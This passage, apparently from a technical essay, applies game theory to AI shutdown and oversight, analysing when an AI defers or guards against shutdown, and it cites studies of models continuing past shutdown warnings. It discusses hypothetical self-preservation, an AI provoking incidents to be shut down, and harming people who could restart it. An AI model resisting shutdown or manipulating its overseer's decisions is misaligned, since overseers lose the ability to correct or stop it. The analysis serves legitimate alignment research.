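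In the game with two players and two actions, Kajii and Morris's test is enough to show that the cooperative outcome is robust. The test requires the players' thresholds to sum to less than 1, and they do once the loss is shared, because sharing lowers each threshold from 60% to *L*/(*M* + 2*L*), or 37.5%. Potentials can also show robustness in games that fail this test. In one of Ui's examples, two players with a common payoff have three actions each, and the game has three equilibria, worth 4, 3 and 3. Each player needs 60% confidence to play its part in the best one. The thresholds sum to 1.2, so the test fails, but the best equilibrium is robust because it has the highest potential. An overseer with three levels of permission and an AI with three levels of deference could face a similar game.

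Potentials also help with larger groups. Suppose *n* parties each get *M* if all of them cooperate, 0 if none do, and −*L* otherwise. The multiplier is 1 + *L*/*M* for any *n*. If the losses were private, an overseer and nine AIs could cooperate robustly only if each one's loss was below a ninth of its gain. Adding parties still has a drawback, since it raises η, the chance that at least one of them is abnormal.

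### Two equally good outcomes

Ui's theorem requires a single best outcome. If two outcomes tie for best, *G*₁ − *G*₂ is zero and the bound is meaningless. If they nearly tie, the multiplier is very large. The best outcomes tie in the example where waiting could mean either L or M and each side needed 5/9 confidence in the other's convention.

A simpler case shows why the theorem cannot extend to ties. Suppose an overseer and an AI each get 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 if they don't. If a few AIs always follow one of the conventions, a chain of messages like the one in the email game can make that convention the only equilibrium. This works for either convention, so neither is robust, even though the overseer and the AI have identical payoffs.

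A weaker guarantee may still hold for a set of outcomes. *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria* (Morris and Ui, 2002) describes a game in which each of two players has three actions. If both choose from the first two, one player gets 3 and the other gets 2. One player gets the 3 when their actions match, and the other gets it when they differ. If both choose the third action, each gets 1, and any other combination pays nothing. The paper proves that every nearby game has an equilibrium in which both players almost always choose from the first two actions, but it doesn't determine which of the two they choose. For shutdown, a result like this would guarantee some form of cooperation without specifying which. Such a guarantee doesn't cover every tie for the highest potential, because Takahashi found a game in 2020 in which even the full set of outcomes with the highest potential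 is not robust.

### Private information from the start

Ui's theorem doesn't cover games that start with private information, such as off-switch games. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, revised March 2026) shows that in these games, shared payoffs are no longer enough to make an ordinary equilibrium robust.

In their example, two players each choose α or β. There are two equally likely states, and neither player has any information about which is true. In state 1 both get 1 if their actions match, and in state 2 both get 1 if their actions differ. Otherwise both get 0. Every pair of strategies has an expected payoff of 1/2, so every pair is an equilibrium.

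Now add a rare third state in which player 1 always prefers α and player 2 wants to differ from player 1. Chance draws a number *n*, which equals *k* with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. The rare state occurs if *n* is 0, state 1 if *n* is odd, and state 2 if *n* is even and above 0. Player 1 can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. Player 2 can't tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. Apart from the rare state, each player still thinks states 1 and 2 are almost equally likely. But the players' choices are now fully determined:

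1. Player 1 chooses α if *n* is 0.
2. If player 2 sees that *n* is 0 or 1, it thinks 0 slightly more likely. Player 1 chooses α there, and player 2 wants to differ, so it chooses β.
3. If player 1 sees that *n* is 1 or 2, it thinks 1 slightly more likely. Player 2 chooses β there, and in state 1 the players want to match, so player 1 chooses β.
4. If player 2 sees that *n* is 2 or 3, it thinks 2 slightly more likely. Player 1 chooses β there, and in state 2 the players want to differ, so player 2 chooses α.

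Continuing in this way, the players match every time in state 1 and differ every time in state 2, so they get 1 instead of 1/2. No equilibrium of the original game comes close to this behaviour, because players with no information can't make their actions depend on the state. So none of those equilibria is robust, although the disturbance made both players better off.

Neither player's observation alone reveals anything about the state, but the two together reveal it completely. The example with two conventions has the same structure. Neither side's observation changes the 50% chance that the plan is good, so the overseer's and the AI's beliefs at every level are the same as if they had observed nothing. Without the observations, their best payoff is 0, but with them they can get 1. So even a complete description of what each side believes about the other's beliefs does not determine the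 best payoff they can get.

### What survives in off-switch games

Morris and Ui look for robustness in a wider class of outcomes, the belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a hypothetical device privately recommends an action to each player, and each player does best to follow the recommendation. The recommendation gives the player no new information about the state or about what the other player knows. Morris and Ui proved that in any game with a potential, the set of these equilibria with the highest expected potential is robust. When payoffs are shared, these are the equilibria with the highest expected payoff.

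If only one equilibrium achieves the maximum payoff, it is robust by itself. The original off-switch game has only one such equilibrium if the AI thinks *U* could be positive or negative but not exactly zero. The maximum then requires the AI to defer every time and the overseer to approve exactly the good plans, and no device can improve on that.

The File Deletion Game of Garber and colleagues also has a single best equilibrium. The maximum expected payoff over every device that meets the definition is still 7/4, and only the pair of strategies described earlier achieves it. That pair is therefore robust, including the AI's policy of running legacy code without asking. Shared payoffs protect the best joint outcome against small errors, so they protect deferral only where deferral is part of that outcome. Both applications are derivations from Morris and Ui's theorem.

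The guarantee is also weaker than Ui's in one respect. It ensures only that every nearby game has a nearby correlated equilibrium, and reaching that equilibrium may require a correlation device that the overseer and the AI don't have.

No device is necessary in a supermodular game with a potential if a single ordinary equilibrium maximises the expected potential. A game is supermodular if we can rank each player's actions from low to high so that, in every state, a higher action by one player never lowers the other's gain from moving to a higher action. The two-sided shutdown game is supermodular because the two sides' choices are complements.

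Off-switch games generally don't. The overseer's approval matters only if the AI waits:

| The AI's action | What her approval adds to the payoff |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act | 0 |
| Wait | *U* |

For the game to be supermodular, the entries in the right-hand column must never fall as we move up the ranking of the AI's actions, so waiting must rank highest if *U* is positive and lowest if *U* is negative. The ranking has to be the same in every state, and reversing the overseer's ranking only swaps the two cases. No ranking therefore works if *U* can have either sign, which is the only case in which the overseer's decision is useful. The correlated version of the theorem still applies, so the best equilibria of off-switch games remain robust in that weaker sense.

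Morris and Ui give an example of a supermodular game that resembles the global game with *c* = 1. The value of cooperation, θ, is a positive whole-number power of *r*, where *r* is just below 1, and each player can't distinguish certain neighbouring values of θ. Since θ is always between 0 and 1, neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The game has three equilibria without randomisation, in which the players always cooperate, never cooperate, or cooperate only when θ is above a cutoff. Only the third is robust, and its cutoff is close to one half when neighbouring values of θ are similar. This supports the earlier prediction of a cutoff of *c*/2, even for an overseer who would never trust an AI that she knew was guarding.

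These losses are private. If both players bore the cost when one cooperated alone, cooperation would have a potential of θ and mutual refusal a potential of 0. Cooperating would then be best in every state, so always cooperating would be the robust equilibrium.

### When payoffs are almost shared

A trained AI is unlikely to share its overseer's payoffs exactly. Kajii and Morris's definition of robustness doesn't allow for frequent small differences. In *Strict robustness to incomplete information*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023) use a stricter definition, which requires an equilibrium to also survive when players' expected payoffs are usually only close to the model's. They proved that if a supermodular game has a single outcome with the highest potential, that outcome is strictly robust.

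Cooperation in the shutdown game with shared losses is therefore strictly robust. Suppose each payoff in the table could be off by up to *d*. In the worst case, the AI's gain from deferring to an overseer who trusts it falls from *M* + *L* to *M* + *L* − 2*d*, and its loss from deferring to one who restricts it rises from *L* to *L* + 2*d*. The same applies to the overseer. Cooperation remains robust if the gain is still larger than the loss, which requires *d* < *M*/4, regardless of the size of the shared loss. With *M* = 2, every payoff can be off by almost 0.5.

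Making an AI indifferent to shutdown does not provide such a margin. Morris and colleagues give the example of a game in which every payoff is zero. Every pair of independently chosen strategies is robust in the ordinary sense, but none is strictly robust. An AI that is exactly indifferent between deferring and guarding has the same weakness, because the slightest preference for guarding would lead it to guard.

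A small reward for deferring fixes this. If the AI gets an extra 0.1 for deferring whatever the overseer does, it will still defer as long as each of its payoffs is off by less than 0.05. Oyama and Takahashi (2024) generalize this remedy in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited*. They call an outcome approximately robust if it survives when players may choose nearly best actions. In supermodular games with two actions per player, an outcome is approximately robust exactly when some arbitrarily small change in the payoffs would make it strictly robust.

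Oyama and Takahashi also proved that in these games a generalised potential is necessary for robustness as well as sufficient, at least for the outcomes in which everyone cooperates or everyone refuses. For joint cooperation, each player's gain from cooperating, after rescaling, only has to be at least as large as the increase in the generalised potential. A designer can therefore give an AI more reason to defer than the potential requires without losing the guarantee.

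Morris and colleagues say it is unknown whether strict robustness requires the game to be supermodular. So if *U* can be positive or negative in an off-switch game, their theorem does not guarantee that the best equilibrium survives when the AI's payoffs differ slightly from the overseer's.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati use a potential for a different purpose. Their Oversight Game runs over many steps, and the human can correct the AI or shut it down only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee it instead of trusting it. Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the human does not lose by it.

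One condition is that the game has a potential for long-run values, meaning that any change in a player's policy changes that player's value and the potential by the same amount. Each player's value is then the potential plus a remainder that its own policy doesn't affect. The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to acting. If that switch benefits the AI, it raises the potential, and because the human's remainder doesn't fall, the human's value rises too.

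The result depends heavily on the ask-burden assumption. The two-sided shutdown game with private losses has a potential but violates the assumption, because the overseer's remainder falls by *L* when the AI switches from deferring to guarding. If *M* = 2, *L* = 3 and the overseer trusts the AI half the time, the AI gains 0.5 by guarding instead of deferring, and she loses 2.5.

If both players receive the same reward, both conditions hold, but the theorem is trivial because anything that benefits the AI also benefits the human. Overman and Bayati also describe a case without identical rewards, in which overseeing always means shutting the AI down. To satisfy the ask-burden assumption there, they assume that the human values letting the AI continue at least as much as the AI does. This excludes an AI that values staying on more than its overseer does, which is the usual worry about shutdown.

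The theorem does not require common knowledge, because it compares values with the human's policy held fixed. But it concerns the AI's actual gain, so an AI that overestimates the benefit of acting alone could still harm the human.

Overman and Bayati also prove approximate versions. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, an AI that gains by acting alone can lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so even small differences in reward can add up over a long deployment.

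Experiments tested the shared-reward version in two settings. The first was a grid in which an AI had learned an efficient route before the experimenters placed lava on it. The AI then learned when to ask, while a simulated human separately learned when to oversee, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. In the second, the experimenters fine-tuned two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In risky states, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe states, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. Both models trained on the same reward, so this experiment did not test an AI and overseer with different aims.

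The payoffs help explain why learning worked so well. On the grid, a violation carried a penalty of 50 for both sides, while asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. At a single dangerous step, asking is therefore worthwhile if the AI thinks there is at least a 0.2% chance that the human will oversee, and both learners began by choosing to ask or oversee about half the time. Even next to the lava, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI acts without asking and the human trusts it, because asking or overseeing alone incurs the 0.1 penalty without preventing a violation.

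## What survives arbitrary errors in higher-order beliefs

Kajii and Morris's test of robustness assumes that the overseer and the AI share a prior under which abnormal payoffs are rare. In practice, nobody may know whether this is true. Tests might show what an AI believes about the payoffs and about the overseer's beliefs, and perhaps a level or two beyond that, but no test covers infinitely many levels. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz asked what we can still predict when we know players' beliefs only roughly and only up to some finite level.

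### The structure theorem

The theorem covers games with finitely many players and actions in which every action is strictly best in some possible state, whatever the others do. In the two-sided shutdown game, this richness condition means there could be an AI that always prefers to guard, one that always prefers to defer, an overseer who always prefers to restrict and one who always prefers to trust, though nobody has to think any of them likely.

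Two types count as close if their beliefs nearly agree at the first *k* levels, for some large *k*, even if they differ completely above that. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that if an action is rationalizable for a type in a finite model, then it is the only rationalizable action for some types arbitrarily close to that one. It remains the only one if those types' beliefs change slightly. The nearby types can even come from models with a common prior, so assuming a common prior doesn't rule them out.

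All four actions in the two-sided game are rationalizable when the payoffs are common knowledge. Therefore, for any *k*, there is an AI that knows the payoffs, knows that the overseer knows them, and so on through *k* levels, but whose only rationalizable action is to guard. Another AI has the same beliefs through *k* levels, but its only rationalizable action is to defer, so an engineer who had checked only those levels could not tell the two apart.

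A prediction survives small errors in beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable action. This holds even if we assume that players reach the equilibrium with the highest payoffs or the risk-dominant one. But when only one action is rationalizable, small errors never make another one rationalizable. A shutdown guarantee therefore survives small errors exactly when deferral is the AI's only rationalizable action.

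The email game shows how the same payoffs can lead to opposite results. Suppose cooperating together is worth 0.4 to each side and cooperating alone costs 0.6. There is also a second state, as likely as the first, in which no messages go out, and half of all messages get lost. If cooperation does harm in the second state, both sides always refuse, as before. Now let the second state be one in which cooperating together is worth 1.2 and cooperating alone is still worth 0.2:

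1. An overseer who has heard nothing gives this better state a probability of 2/3. Trusting is worth at least 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6, so she trusts.
2. An AI that has sent its message and received no confirmation gives a probability of 2/3 to her having heard nothing, in which case she trusts. Deferring is worth at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.07, so it defers.
3. The same calculation applies after every further message, so both sides always cooperate.

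This version needs an unreliable channel. If one third of messages or fewer got lost, step 2 would fail.

### How the proof works

The general proof builds a similar chain for any game. To make guarding the AI's only option:

1. Take an overseer who is certain of a state in which restricting is best whatever the AI does. She can only restrict.
2. Take an AI with the normal beliefs about the payoffs that is certain it faces this overseer. It can only guard. Its beliefs are abnormal from the second level up.
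3. Take an overseer with the normal beliefs about the payoffs who is certain that she faces the AI from step 2. She can only restrict, and her beliefs are abnormal from the third level up.
4. Continue until the first *k* levels are all normal.

If an action is only tied for best, a small extra probability on a state in which it is dominant breaks the tie.

Kajii and Morris find that some equilibria are robust, which is compatible with the theorem because they define a small change differently. In the second version of the email game, the normal payoffs have a prior probability of only one half, so Kajii and Morris would not treat that version as close to the original game. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many situations have no earlier stage at which the players shared a prior, and that theorists add such a stage only to describe the players' present beliefs. An AI and its overseer seem to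 be in such a situation.

Weinstein and Yildiz concede that a real prior would help. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% probability to common knowledge of the payoffs and 10% to each version of the email game, and then establishes that the AI knows the payoffs through ten levels. This happens in only one in 2,048 plays of either email game, so the analyst can be over 99.98% sure that the payoffs are common knowledge. If the channel lost only 1% of messages, the analyst could be only about 90% sure from the same evidence.

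### Ruling out some extreme possibilities

Richness is a strong assumption, since a designer may have good reason to exclude some payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, proved a version of the theorem without it. This version builds a list of actions, starting with those that are dominant in some possible state. It then repeatedly adds each action that is the unique best reply to some belief about the state and about opponents who use only listed actions, until the list stops growing. A small change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action on the final list the only rationalizable one, as long as beliefs that opponents use only listed actions justify it.

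A few extreme states can be enough to put every action on the list. In one of Penta's examples, two people each propose an amount of a public good (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1), and society provides the average. Only 0 and 1 are ever dominant, but all five amounts end up on the list.

In the two-sided shutdown game, the result depends on which extreme kinds of AI are possible. The table is derived from Penta's theorem and assumes that the overseer's own payoffs are never extreme:

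| Extreme AIs that are possible | Actions on the list | What small errors in beliefs can force |
|---|---|---|
| One that always prefers to guard | Guard, Restrict | Refusal only |
| One that always prefers to defer | Defer, Trust | Cooperation only |
| Both | All four | Either |

The size of the loss from cooperating alone makes no difference here. A designer would like to be in the second row, but that would require common knowledge that AIs that always guard are impossible, and making them very rare is not enough.

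### Deferral in the off-switch game

In the original off-switch game the overseer's best choice doesn't depend on her beliefs about the AI, so deferral ought to pass the test. Whether it does depends on how we describe the game. Suppose first that each side commits to a complete plan without seeing the other's. If the AI's action is worth +6 or −4 with equal probability, its expected payoffs are:

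| Overseer's plan | AI acts | AI switches itself off | AI waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if good, refuse if bad | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Refuse if good, approve if bad | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Always approve | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who is certain that the AI will act without asking gets the same payoff from all four plans, so even the perverse plan in the second row is a best reply. An AI that expects that plan does better by acting without asking. Because each belief supports the other, bypassing the overseer is rationalizable, and deferral fails the test.

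The trouble comes from a plan that the overseer would have no reason to carry out, since she would do better to answer well if the AI did ask. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) takes this into account by using weak rationalizability, a concept for games played in steps. Under this concept, players choose well at every point their own plan allows them to reach, including points they did not expect, and they start the game with common belief that everyone does so.

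Under this requirement only the first row remains. Waiting is worth 3 and is the AI's only rationalizable choice. Penta proved in 2010 that small errors in beliefs cannot bring back a strategy that weak rationalizability excludes, so deferral survives them. It also survives some fairly large errors, because the AI still needs only just over 60% confidence that the overseer will answer well, and higher-order beliefs have no effect.

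The result is weaker when the overseer doesn't know *U*. In the File Deletion Game, she knows her operating system's version and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. If she did not expect the AI to ask, weak rationalizability allows her to draw any conclusion from a request. If she takes it to mean legacy code, she agrees if her system is version 1.0 and refuses if it is version 2.0. An AI with modern code would then expect −2.5 from waiting for her answer and 0 from acting or switching itself off, so it would not wait.

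Strong rationalizability is a stricter rule that requires a surprised player to keep assuming the other is rational for as long as the evidence allows. Wang proved that its predictions also survive small errors in initial beliefs. The rule does not settle the File Deletion Game, because an AI could rationally wait with either kind of code if it expected the overseer to interpret the request correctly.

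### Remote possibilities and conventions

A strategy in a dynamic game can't be strictly dominant if part of it may never be used, so the original richness condition fails in such games. Chen and Penta separately extended the structure theorem to these games under weaker conditions. Wang then showed that the theorem holds exactly when every strategy that is rationalizable for some type is the only rationalizable strategy for some type with the same hard information about the payoffs.

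Wang's main example resembles the choice between two conventions. Suppose an AI can stop safely, which gives it and its overseer 2 each, or continue. If it continues, each gets 3 when both follow the same convention, left or right. If they follow different ones, the overseer gets 0 and the AI gets ω for choosing left or −ω for choosing right. When it is common knowledge that ω is 0, every strategy is rationalizable.

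Now suppose ω could also be 4. The overseer and the AI may still be certain that it is 0, and certain of each other's certainty at every level, as long as they do not treat 4 as impossible. If ω were 4, the AI's best plan would be to continue and choose left, whatever the overseer did. Small errors in beliefs can now single out only the left convention, so predicting it is robust. If ω could also be −4, small errors could single out either convention or make the AI stop.

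Doubt about what the other side can see affects predictions in a similar way. Penta and Zuazo-Garin studied games in which the payoffs are common knowledge but each player may suspect that the other will see its move before replying. Wang extended their analysis to partial views of the move. A player's first-mover action is the one it would choose if it moved first and the other player saw it. Wang proved that we can robustly predict that each player will choose either its own first-mover action or its best reply to the other player's first-mover action.

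In the two-sided shutdown game, the AI cooperates by deferring and the overseer by trusting it. Either side would cooperate if it moved first in full view, because the other would then cooperate too, so the prediction is cooperation. Small errors about visibility can make deferring the AI's only rationalizable choice, but never guarding, however much a side loses by cooperating alone. This application is a derivation, and it fails if an AI with conflicting aims is also possible, since small errors could then force refusal again. The application still gives an overseer a reason to let the AI think that she might inspect the off switch before deciding whether to trust it.

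### Repeated oversight

Oversight usually continues over many rounds, and repetition adds equilibria. In the repeated shutdown game with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, either side can guarantee itself 0 per round by refusing. If both sides are patient enough, some equilibria give each side an average of 0.95 per round, and others give each side 0.05.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2009) proved in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* that, for each of these averages, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to common knowledge under which each side has only one rationalizable plan and expects approximately that average. A slightly weaker result holds if the players have common knowledge that the same game repeats and of how much they value the future, so that only the payoffs of a single round are in doubt. The plan is then unique up to any date we choose, rather than forever.

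The players in these constructions learn about their own payoffs from unexpected moves. In a prisoners' dilemma played twice, for example, each player does better to defect in any single round. But a player might give a tiny probability to a different game in which it gains by cooperating, and believe that only an opponent in that game would cooperate in the first round. If the opponent does cooperate, the player concludes that it is in the different game and cooperates in the second round. An AI could react to unexpected trust in the same way.

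A long record of cooperation therefore doesn't make continued deferral certain by this standard. Weinstein and Yildiz report a more favorable result by Chassang and Takahashi for cases where the two sides have a common prior and abnormal payoffs are rare and independent from round to round. An equilibrium of the repeated game is then robust if each round's cooperative choice is risk-dominant once we add the value of future cooperation to the payoffs. Suppose each side sees what the other did, and any refusal ends cooperation for good. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, successful cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, while a side that cooperates alone still loses 2. Cooperation is then robust when δ is above one half. If that loss were 9, δ would have to exceed 8/9.

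### Ranking deference above the task

An AI that always prefers to defer passes the uniqueness test in any of these games, because its choice doesn't depend on what it believes about the overseer. Thornley's theorem shows how hard such an AI is to design. As Thorstad restates it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what results. Nayebi drops this condition and gives the AI five separate goals:

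1. Deference: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or for switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any expected change in whether the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message the AI sends is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well the AI could achieve a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
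5. The task: a payoff between −*B* and *B*.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 that satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₄ > 2*B*α₅/|*c*|

where |*c*| is the smallest caution penalty that the task must not outweigh. Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that in a single round the AI then always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within those limits.

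The overseer still needs to know a lot. The AI loses points for switching itself off, so it proposes even plans it expects to go badly, and she has to catch them. Nayebi proved that corrigibility alone does not make the AI beneficial. To guarantee a non-negative expected payoff, Nayebi also assumes, following Carey and Everitt, that the overseer is vigilant and shutdown is safe. The AI's reports can help her, but an AI that sends no message also gets full marks for truthfulness. If the task payoff omits something she cares about, the AI may have no reason to mention it.

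She must also believe that the AI has these goals. This is a first-order belief, so errors at higher levels don't matter, but the belief may be hard to justify. Nayebi proved that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a fixed number of steps is feasible.

### How much error the ranking can tolerate

A trained AI would have only learned approximations of the five goals. Nayebi's bound for a single round is

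P(failure) ≤ *C* · (ε_control + 4ε_model)

where ε_control measures how far the AI falls short of the best policy and ε_model is the largest error in its total utility. *C* is smaller when the weights satisfy the three conditions by wider margins. For example, let *B* be 10, let |*c*| be 0.1, and let the weights be 1000, 550, 500, 400 and 1. *C* is then about 0.053. Even with perfect planning, a failure rate below 1% requires ε_model to be under 0.05, although waiting instead of acting changes the deference term by 2,000. If the learned deference score is wrong by 0.01 in some situation, the total is wrong by 10 and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories, which is much harder to ensure.

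The bounds for many rounds are weaker still. They require each margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the first four weights plus *B*α₅, where γ is the weight on each round relative to the one before. One of the margins can never exceed α₄, while the conditions make that sum larger than 4.5α₄. So γ must be below 0.1, which means the AI would have to care almost entirely about the present round. The published guarantee of a benefit over many rounds requires the expected task payoff always to equal its maximum, *B*, and even then allows no error.

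Nayebi has become more cautious about applying the design. The 2025 version called it "implementable" and suggested a signal for each goal in current language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. The 2026 version drops these suggestions and says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current models.

Benavoli and colleagues also put shutdown above the task, but in a strict order instead of a weighted sum. They point out that a finite bonus for obeying can fail when the AI has many tasks. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, more than ten unfinished tasks outweigh obeying. With a strict order, the task matters only when two options comply equally well with the overseer's instruction. They recommend building in the compliance layer and learning only the task from people's choices. If the training data omit whether the overseer had ordered a shutdown,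 the AI may learn to prefer whichever outcome is more common.

They acknowledge that strict priorities work badly for uncertain outcomes. An AI whose first rule was "do not kill" could never drive a car, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid this problem. Nayebi's penalties for expected changes to the switch and for side effects are more vulnerable to it, because almost any useful action might incur a small penalty. For side effects, Nayebi suggests ignoring changes below a threshold.

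Thorstad objects that designs for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models less useful, and doubts that the evidence justifies it. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models kept working past a shutdown warning in at least 88% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced that rate to 2% or less in two of the three. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

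A defender of Nayebi's design can reply that the tax depends on communication. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting reduces the payoff only if the AI doesn't report which code it has or the overseer misunderstands the report. The studies Thorstad cites also used harmless tasks, but the guarantee matters most for more capable AIs in untested situations.

### Having no preference about shutdown

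Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent has preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. By the theorem, the agent then has no reason to press the shutdown button or to prevent it from being pressed.

Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 10 if it runs to the end of a task and 1 if the overseer shuts it down early. Guarding against shutdown cuts the chance of shutdown from 40% to 5% and lowers the payoff by 0.1 in either case. An ordinary maximiser expects 6.4 from deferring and 9.45 from guarding, so it guards. An AI with Thornley's preferences compares the two options separately for each outcome. Deferring gives it 10 rather than 9.9 if it runs to the end, and 1 rather than 0.9 if it is shut down early. Deferring is better in both cases, so the AI defers whatever it believes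 about the chance that the overseer will shut it down.

Unlike indifference, a lack of preference between shutting down and staying on can survive a small bonus for staying on. But the AI has a reason not to guard against shutdown only if guarding makes it worse off in some way.

The AI's beliefs about the overseer also matter if the overseer can restrict it without shutting it down. Suppose that, over a full run, deferring is worth 10 to the AI if she trusts it and 4 if she restricts it, while guarding is worth 7 either way. The AI then defers only if it is at least 50% sure that she trusts it. She therefore needs to believe both that training produced the intended preferences and that the AI does not expect harmful restrictions.

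An agent with incomplete preferences also needs a way to choose between options it cannot compare. Benavoli and colleagues, who study incomplete preferences about the task, proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives in that case. This does not guarantee that the AI will defer, because in their model an AI facing incomparable options stays undecided. Thornley proposes having the agent choose at random between different shutdown times. Thorstad's objection about usefulness applies here too, since an agent that ignores the chance of shutdown may plan badly for it.

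### Wanting to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. The overseer gives it a task and presses the shutdown button when it finishes. Such an AI has no reason to disable the button, whatever it believes about her. But Thornley's theorem implies that it will press the button itself if it can, so she has to keep the button out of its reach.

The AI's beliefs about the overseer still determine how it behaves until she presses the off switch. If it expects her to press with 80% probability after a finished task and 95% after an alarming incident, it has a reason to cause an incident to raise its chance of being shut down. She can't easily remove this incentive, because an off switch is useful only if she presses it when something alarming happens. Even if she always pressed it in both cases, the AI would either finish the task or cause an incident,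 whichever took less work.

Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem offers a partial defence. It does not forbid an agent from causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That reasoning applies to an AI that warns the overseer about a danger it has found, but not to one that creates a danger to make her press the button.

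The AI must also expect to stay off. If it thinks people may restart it, it has a reason to stop them, perhaps by damaging its own hardware or harming anyone able to repair it. An overseer who relies on this design therefore has to know whether the AI wants to be shut down once or permanently, and what it believes she will do after she presses the button.

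## How people and AI models reason about each other's beliefs

Rubinstein proved that rational players in the electronic mail game fail to cooperate however many messages they exchange. He doubted that people would play that way, and asked what you would do if your screen showed that your computer had sent 17 messages. He suspected that our intuition differs from the proof because people do not reason by mathematical induction. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) gives a similar example, in which two generals tell their queen that they weren't ready to attack after only seventeen messages.

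*Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) describes an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people played a version of the email game several times with randomly chosen partners. In the early rounds very few people refused to cooperate, and nobody refused after seeing six or more messages. In later rounds people wanted more and more messages before they would cooperate, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. This collapse was not inevitable in theory, because an exchange with a maximum length can have a cooperative equilibrium. Strzalecki suggests that the players may have changed their minds about how far others reason, or that practice led them to reason further themselves. An overseer who works with the same AI every day is probably more like the players in the later rounds than those in the early ones.

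The proof assumes that both sides can tell every number of messages apart, take each other's rationality for granted at every level, and reason through as many steps as necessary. Critics have questioned each assumption.

### Losing count

Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, considers players who can't tell some of the counts apart. In one example, a player's machine can't display 18, so it shows 17 for two turns and then jumps to 19.

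The same fault would restore cooperation in the shutdown version. Let the gain be 2 and the loss 3, and let 1% of messages get lost. An AI whose counter shows 17 has sent either 17 or 18 messages, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the overseer trusts it only if her own system has sent at least 17:

| Messages sent by the AI and the overseer | Her choice |
|---|---|
| 17, 16 | Restrict |
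| 17, 17 | Trust |
| 18, 17 | Trust |
| 18, 18 | Trust |

The four outcomes are about equally likely, so the AI thinks there is about a 25% chance that the overseer will restrict it. If its counter worked, that chance would be just over 50%. At 25%, deferring is worth about +0.73, so the AI defers. An overseer whose system has sent 17 messages knows that the AI's counter shows 17, because it does so in both outcomes she considers possible, and she therefore trusts the AI. Both sides also cooperate at higher counts, even where the AI's counter is correct. A single gap in the AI's counting is enough for cooperation in about 72% of the cases where their aims are compatible.

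People are more likely to lump all high numbers together. If the AI treats every count of five or more as "enough", it is 99% sure that its fifth message arrived, and deferring is worth 1.95, the same as in a one-message exchange.

However, the overseer has to know that the AI counts this way. If she thinks it can tell 5 from 6, she expects it to guard, so she restricts. An AI that expects her to restrict will guard, however roughly it counts. If the AI treats "five or more" as a single category, it must be about 61% sure that she knows this and acts on it, or it will still guard. Dulleck also studies a player who becomes more likely to lose track as the count rises, and assumes in that case that this probability is common knowledge, or at least common belief. Rough counting therefore replaces one assumption about shared beliefs with another. The new assumption is easier to satisfy because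 a designer can announce that the counter stops at five, but that amounts to limiting the length of the exchange.

### Doubting the other side's rationality

The proof rules out an argument that seems reasonable. In Lederman's example, a general who has just received his fourth message admits that the other general doesn't know it arrived. But he reasons that the other has received three messages and that any sensible person would attack after three, so he should attack too.

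Lederman responds that the proof shows only that if the generals commonly believe that both are rational, and share some other common background beliefs, they will attack only if they commonly believe that they will. Since attacking after a few messages plainly makes sense, Lederman concludes that people do not have all of these common beliefs. The one most likely to be missing is common belief in each other's rationality. Lederman shows that rational generals can attack without common belief that they will if their belief in each other's rationality holds through any finite number of levels but not all of them.

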